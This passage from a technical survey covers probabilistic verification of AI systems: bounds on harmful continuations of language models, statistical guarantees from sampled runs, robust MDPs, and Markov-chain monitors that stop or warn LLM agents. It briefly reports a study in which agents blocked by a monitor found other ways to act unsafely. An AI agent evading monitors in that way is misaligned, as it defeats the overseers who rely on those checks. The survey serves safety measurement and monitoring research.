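
Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use an "unknown" state and check the resulting chain with Storm. They had Mistral-7B continue the words "The player won because" for five tokens. At each step they kept up to 15 tokens, stopping once the combined probability of those tokens reached 0.8. The chain had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. The text leaned towards male terms with probability 0.0365 and towards female terms with probability 0.003.

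These figures are lower bounds for the full model. Even if the 15-token limit never applied, the tree is only guaranteed to hold 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability, so the probability of male-leaning text could be as high as 0.71. A large lower bound can still be informative. After the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B produced a close match to the original text with probability at least 0.33, compared with 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

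*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to look for harmful continuations that ordinary tests miss. Four models were given 100 harmful requests, and none produced a harmful response when it always chose the most likely token. But the harmful part of the tree had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

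Their trees kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, and another language model judged whether each continuation was harmful. Such short beginnings don't always show how a response will end, so for each model Kapoor and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each of 540 disguised versions of the requests. A separate classifier judged these responses. Prompts whose trees had more probability on harmful continuations tended to produce more harmful responses, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

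### Runs of agents with tools

When an agent uses tools, its tree also contains the tools' responses. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) assume that a tool always gives the same response to the same call, so only the model's tokens affect the probability of a run. If a tool's response were random, its probability would be another factor in the product. They use the deployed agent's token-selection settings, including its rule for dropping unlikely tokens, so their tree describes the deployed policy.

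They tested four models on 72 prompts from a safety benchmark. For each prompt, they took the runs above a likelihood threshold and scored the model by the share of those runs' total probability that belonged to safe runs. On prompts where every model behaved safely when always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.88, so some of its other likely runs were unsafe. Its average over all prompts was 0.52. Each prompt took two to six minutes on average, depending on the model.

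This score is not a bound on the probability of safe behaviour, because it leaves out the runs below the threshold. If the included runs have a total probability of 20%, made up of 18% safe and 2% unsafe, the score is 18/20 = 0.9. The true probability of a safe run could be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.98. In practice the search also runs out of time on some branches, and Lin and colleagues then estimate the scores of those branches from a few sampled continuations.

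Long runs are a problem for any method that explores individual paths. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely run of 1,000 tokens has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so we would need at least 10⁴⁵ complete runs to cover 90% of the probability. We may still be able to prove that an agent is unsafe, because if the first 20 tokens lead to a harmful action, every run that begins with them is harmful. To prove that it is safe, we have to account for nearly all the probability, which is feasible only if most runs end early or if we can rule out harm in whole branches at once.

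## What can be said when the transition probabilities are unknown?

Every method so far assumes the transition probabilities are known. Often nobody knows them, and we can only run the system and record what happens. How much we can learn from these records depends mainly on whether the event has a deadline.

### Sampled runs with a deadline

Suppose we want the probability p that a system fails within 200 steps under a fixed policy. Each run either fails or doesn't, so k independent runs are like k tosses of a coin with unknown bias p. If p̂ is the share of runs that fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives

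Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

The right side is at most δ when k is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs, regardless of the number of states or the length of the deadline. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

If none of n runs fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is at most about 3/n. If p were above 3/n, the probability of n runs without a failure would be below (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is less than 5%. For 18,445 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.016%. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends this kind of exact calculation to any number of failures.

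They also found that many tools rely on approximations such as the textbook interval p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), which miss the true value more often than they should. For example, a system that fails in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. The interval then contains only 0, wrongly implying that the system never fails.

Even a valid interval can mislead if we recompute it after every run and stop when it looks good. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, with probability 1, a standard interval recomputed forever will at some point exclude the true value. Most earlier methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities use their whole error allowance again in each round, so their proofs of correctness fail.

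The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence. To test a candidate value q, we multiply together one factor per run. Each factor is the probability of the actual result under a forecast based on the earlier runs, divided by its probability under q. We reject q if the product ever reaches 20. If q is the true value, each factor averages 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of rejecting it is at most 5%.

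If the forecast starts with all values of p equally likely, 1,000 clean runs rule out every q above about 1%. The bound was 0.3% when the number of runs was fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time makes it about three times looser. Kueffner and colleagues' tool still needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool, partly because it updates its estimates after every sample instead of working in separate rounds.

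### Why events without a deadline are harder

Suppose a system fails with probability p at each step and otherwise stays where it is. If p is one in a million, the probability that it fails within 1,000 steps is 0.1%, almost the same as if p were 0. But the probability that it ever fails is 1, whereas it would be 0 if p were 0.

To distinguish these two cases, we have to run the system long enough that a failure would probably have occurred. If the leak has a probability of one in a million per step, a failure occurs within three million steps with probability 95%. Halving the leak's probability about doubles the number of steps needed. If we know nothing about how small the leak could be, we can't determine from any number of steps without a failure whether the system will eventually fail.

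When transition probabilities are small, even a small error in them can greatly change the probability of an outcome, even if we know that they aren't zero. Let a be the probability that one attempt with "safe" succeeds, and b the probability that it fails. "Always safe" then eventually succeeds with probability a/(a + b), which is 0.75 for a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An error of 0.001 in b hardly changes this result. In the slow version of the example, a is 0.003 and b is 0.001, so the probability of success is again 0.75. But if b could be off by up to 0.001, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.

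### An impossibility result for learning

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this difficulty affects nearly all LTL objectives. They require a learner to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the guarantee must hold in every MDP.

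The proof uses two MDPs, each with a start, a goal and a trap. In the first, "left" leads from the start to the goal with probability p, and "right" leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise the run stays at the start. In the second MDP, the two actions swap effects. The objective is F goal, and the best policy in each MDP achieves it with probability 1.

For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the goal in the two MDPs add up to 1. If we run the policy in both MDPs with the same random numbers, the runs are identical until they leave the start, at the same step and with the same action. One run then enters the goal and the other enters the trap. So if ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of the best in both MDPs.

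Now suppose that the learner draws N samples and none of them leaves the start. Such data are equally likely in both MDPs, so in at least one of them the learner returns a bad policy with probability at least 1/2. Data of this kind occur with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner's total probability of error can be at most δ only if

½ · (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, so N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, N must be at least 2.3 million. As p approaches 0, the required N grows without limit, even when the number of states, the number of actions, ε and δ are fixed.

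Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. Each of these formulas has a loop that satisfies it if repeated forever, but a run can leave the loop at any time for a continuation that violates the formula. In some cases the roles are reversed, so the loop violates the formula and the continuation satisfies it. For "never fail", the loop stays safe and the continuation contains a failure. They label a larger version of the two MDPs with such a loop and continuation, so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal. They also prove that a learner with the required guarantee exists for formulas that a fixed number of steps does decide, such as "success within four steps".

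### What restores the guarantees

A learner can give guarantees for other formulas if it knows more about the MDP. Suppose we know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Then 2,995 steps without a leak are enough to rule one out with 95% confidence. Kueffner and colleagues mostly assume that we know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their bounds then converge to the true value, though convergence can be slow when some probabilities are small.

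Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a time instead of a probability. For a Markov chain, their ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of some bottom component twice. If we know T, we can estimate the probability of an LTL event as follows:

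1. Sample runs of T steps each.
2. For each run, draw a graph of the transitions that occurred, and find its bottom component.
3. Count the run as a success if that component satisfies the acceptance condition.

At most a fraction ε of runs are too short to show the right component, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error. With ε = 0.01, 18,445 runs give an estimate within 0.02 of the true probability at 95% confidence.

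For "always safe" and ε = 0.01, T is 21 steps, since ten attempts finish the task with probability above 0.99 and one more step repeats the final state. If we know only the number of states and the smallest transition probability, Perez and colleagues' general bound on T is about 424,000 steps. Those two quantities are therefore enough in principle to bound T, but the bound can be far larger than T itself.

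For MDPs, they propose an algorithm that treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to certain success. The best policy in this optimistic model keeps trying such actions until the model is accurate in every state the policy reaches. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial if T is counted as a parameter. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because in the two MDPs above T tends to infinity as p tends to 0.

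Yang and colleagues mention two other options. A learner can report whatever error bound it has reached when its time runs out, even if that bound is 1 and therefore useless. Or we can change the objective, for instance by discounting, though the new objective may rank policies differently.

### Sets of transition probabilities

Sampling gives us a range for each transition probability. Suppose we don't know the probabilities for "safe" and try it 958 times. Success, failure and return occur in about 30%, 10% and 60% of the attempts. By Hoeffding's bound, with the 5% error allowance split equally among the three outcomes, all three true probabilities are within 0.05 of the observed shares with 95% confidence.

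A robust MDP replaces each distribution P(· | s, a) by a set of distributions. The interval MDPs that we used to group states into regions are an example. To find the lowest probability of success under "always safe", we take the worst distribution in each first-step equation:

x(s1) = min over P of [P(success) + P(s0) · x(s0)]

We start with the lower end of every range, which is 0.25 for success, 0.05 for failure and 0.55 for s0. These add up to 0.85. We give the remaining 0.15 to the worst outcomes first, so failure gets 0.1, which brings it to its limit of 0.15, and s0 gets the other 0.05. The worst distribution is 0.25 for success, 0.15 for failure and 0.6 for s0, and solving x = 0.25 + 0.6x gives x = 0.625. Giving the 0.15 to the best outcomes first raises x to 0.875.

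So the data confirm a bound of 0.6 but not 0.7. Simulating whole runs would have been more precise for this one question. The 958 attempts make up about 383 complete runs, and Hoeffding's bound on their outcomes gives a range of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. But a model also lets us analyse policies we have never run.

The literature often describes the choice of distribution as a move by an opponent called nature. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, nature may choose again at every step, knowing the agent's action. An agent's policy and a strategy for nature together still determine exactly one path measure. For each step, the product formula multiplies the action's probability under the policy by the next state's probability under the distribution nature chose.

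If nature must choose the transition probabilities once and keep them, fewer path measures are possible. The range from 0.625 to 0.875 stays the same, because once the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, nature faces an ordinary MDP, where some memoryless choice is always worst for reachability. The range does change for the event "the system makes exactly two attempts", which has probability r₁ · (1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities of returning after the first and second attempts. This probability is between 0.2275 and 0.2475 if nature makes one choice for both attempts, and between 0.1925 and 0.2925 if it can choose again for the second.

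The difference can be much larger for an agent that learns from experience. Suppose a robot faces two doors, where one is locked and the other opens with probability 1/2 at each try. If the same door stays locked, a robot that keeps alternating between the doors gets through with probability 1. If the lock can move to whichever door the robot tries, the robot's guaranteed probability of getting through is 0. Many algorithms assume that the transition probabilities for one state and action place no limits on those for another. This would allow both doors to be locked, so the guaranteed probability would again be 0.

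Allowing new choices at every step is the more cautious reading, and it suits an environment that may vary over time. Finding the best policy against the worst such choices can be hard. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* proves that optimising long-run average or undiscounted total rewards in robust MDPs is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, a class of two-player games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

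Leaks are still a problem in robust models. After a million steps without a failure, the range for the leak probability per step is 0 to 0.000003. The probability of failure within 1,000 steps is then at most 0.3%, but the probability of ever failing could be anything from 0 to 1.

The same worst-case reasoning applies when we know how often each safeguard errs but not how the errors are related. Suppose a filter misses private data in 1% of cases, a second check misses it in 2%, and a leak happens only if both miss. If the errors are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.02%, but it rises to its maximum of 1% if the second check misses every case the filter misses. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds on an agent's probability of violating a security policy that hold whatever the correlations are.

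### Markov chains learned from agents' logs

Some systems learn a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and use it to calculate risk while the agent works. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that does this. Each state in its chain records a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. If the calculated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. They learned each chain from 30 runs of the same task, with GPT-4o-mini controlling a simulated robot.

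| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In a driving simulator, the monitor with a threshold of 0.3 warned before every violation and raised no false alarms, though one warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 39 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

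Thirty runs can provide a useful warning, but they are too few to certify the probabilities. Wang and colleagues calculate that it would take between 530 and 100,000 runs of the household chains to keep the error to at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. For the driving chains, 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough for a weaker guarantee about a single event.

For the household chains, they also add 1 to the count of every transition that the domain's rules allow, so that an unseen transition isn't treated as impossible. When there is no deadline, these added counts can determine the answer. Suppose all 1,000 recorded steps from a state stayed there, and the only other allowed transition is to failure. The estimated probability of failing at each step is then 1/1,002, so the probability of eventual failure is 1. Without the added counts, both probabilities would be 0.

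*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks as a Markov chain with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The level depends on the data the agent has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The chain reaches "violated" with probability 1 from every level because it has no state for finishing a task. In the actual runs, only 3% of the debugging tasks and 4% of the system administration tasks ended in a violation.

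They therefore use a horizon of five steps. Over all tasks, the probability of a violation within five steps is 46% from "mild" but only 30% from the supposedly worse level "critical", because "mild" occurs mostly in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation. When they fit a separate chain to each type of task, the probability from "mild" is 85% for communication tasks and below 5% for technical ones.

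Like the operator's single coin toss, the type of task affects the whole run, so the current risk level alone doesn't determine what is likely to happen next. In the running example, suppose the operator commits to "always safe" with probability 0.6 and otherwise to "always risk", and we learn a chain from a very large number of these runs. The system chooses safe on 15/19 of all visits to s1, so the learned chain gives the correct probability of success at the start, 0.65. Because the chain has no memory, it also gives 0.65 after a return to s0. But a run that has returned must be following "always safe", so its true probability of success is 0.75. A monitor that uses a learned chain during a run can therefore get the wrong probability, even if the chain is correct for runs as a whole.

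Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov assumption and rejected it. Their chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75% of the time, compared with 84% for a model that used the last three levels. They kept the simpler chain because a monitor that used the last two levels did no better at detecting violations.

On 72 test runs, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. Much of its accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. By their counts for all 357 runs, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling task would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs, close to the monitor's 95% and 12%. Some of the violations may also be mislabelled, because the labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what its emails contained.

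### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee applies to the policy and environment that produced the model or the samples. Wang and colleagues point out that their error bounds don't cover errors caused by a poor choice of abstract states. More runs bring the learned chain closer to the average transitions between those states, but can't restore information that the states leave out.

A monitor also changes the policy. ProbGuard learns its chains before deployment and doesn't update them, so they don't describe how the agent behaves after a warning. AgentGuard, a related system, keeps updating its model while the agent runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a monitor stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation, because they found other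 ways to act unsafely. The paper concludes that current monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

If the environment changes by a known amount, we can adjust the guarantee with the coupling argument we used for policies. If the real transition distributions are within total variation distance ε of the modelled ones at each step, the probability of any event within T steps changes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. In the platelet study, a shift of 0.001 in each day's demand distribution could raise the probability of a stockout within 100 days from 2.9% to at most 12.4%. This bound assumes the policy stays the same. If developers retrain the agent, we have to rebuild the induced chain from the new network, or collect new logs if we learned the chain from the old agent's runs.
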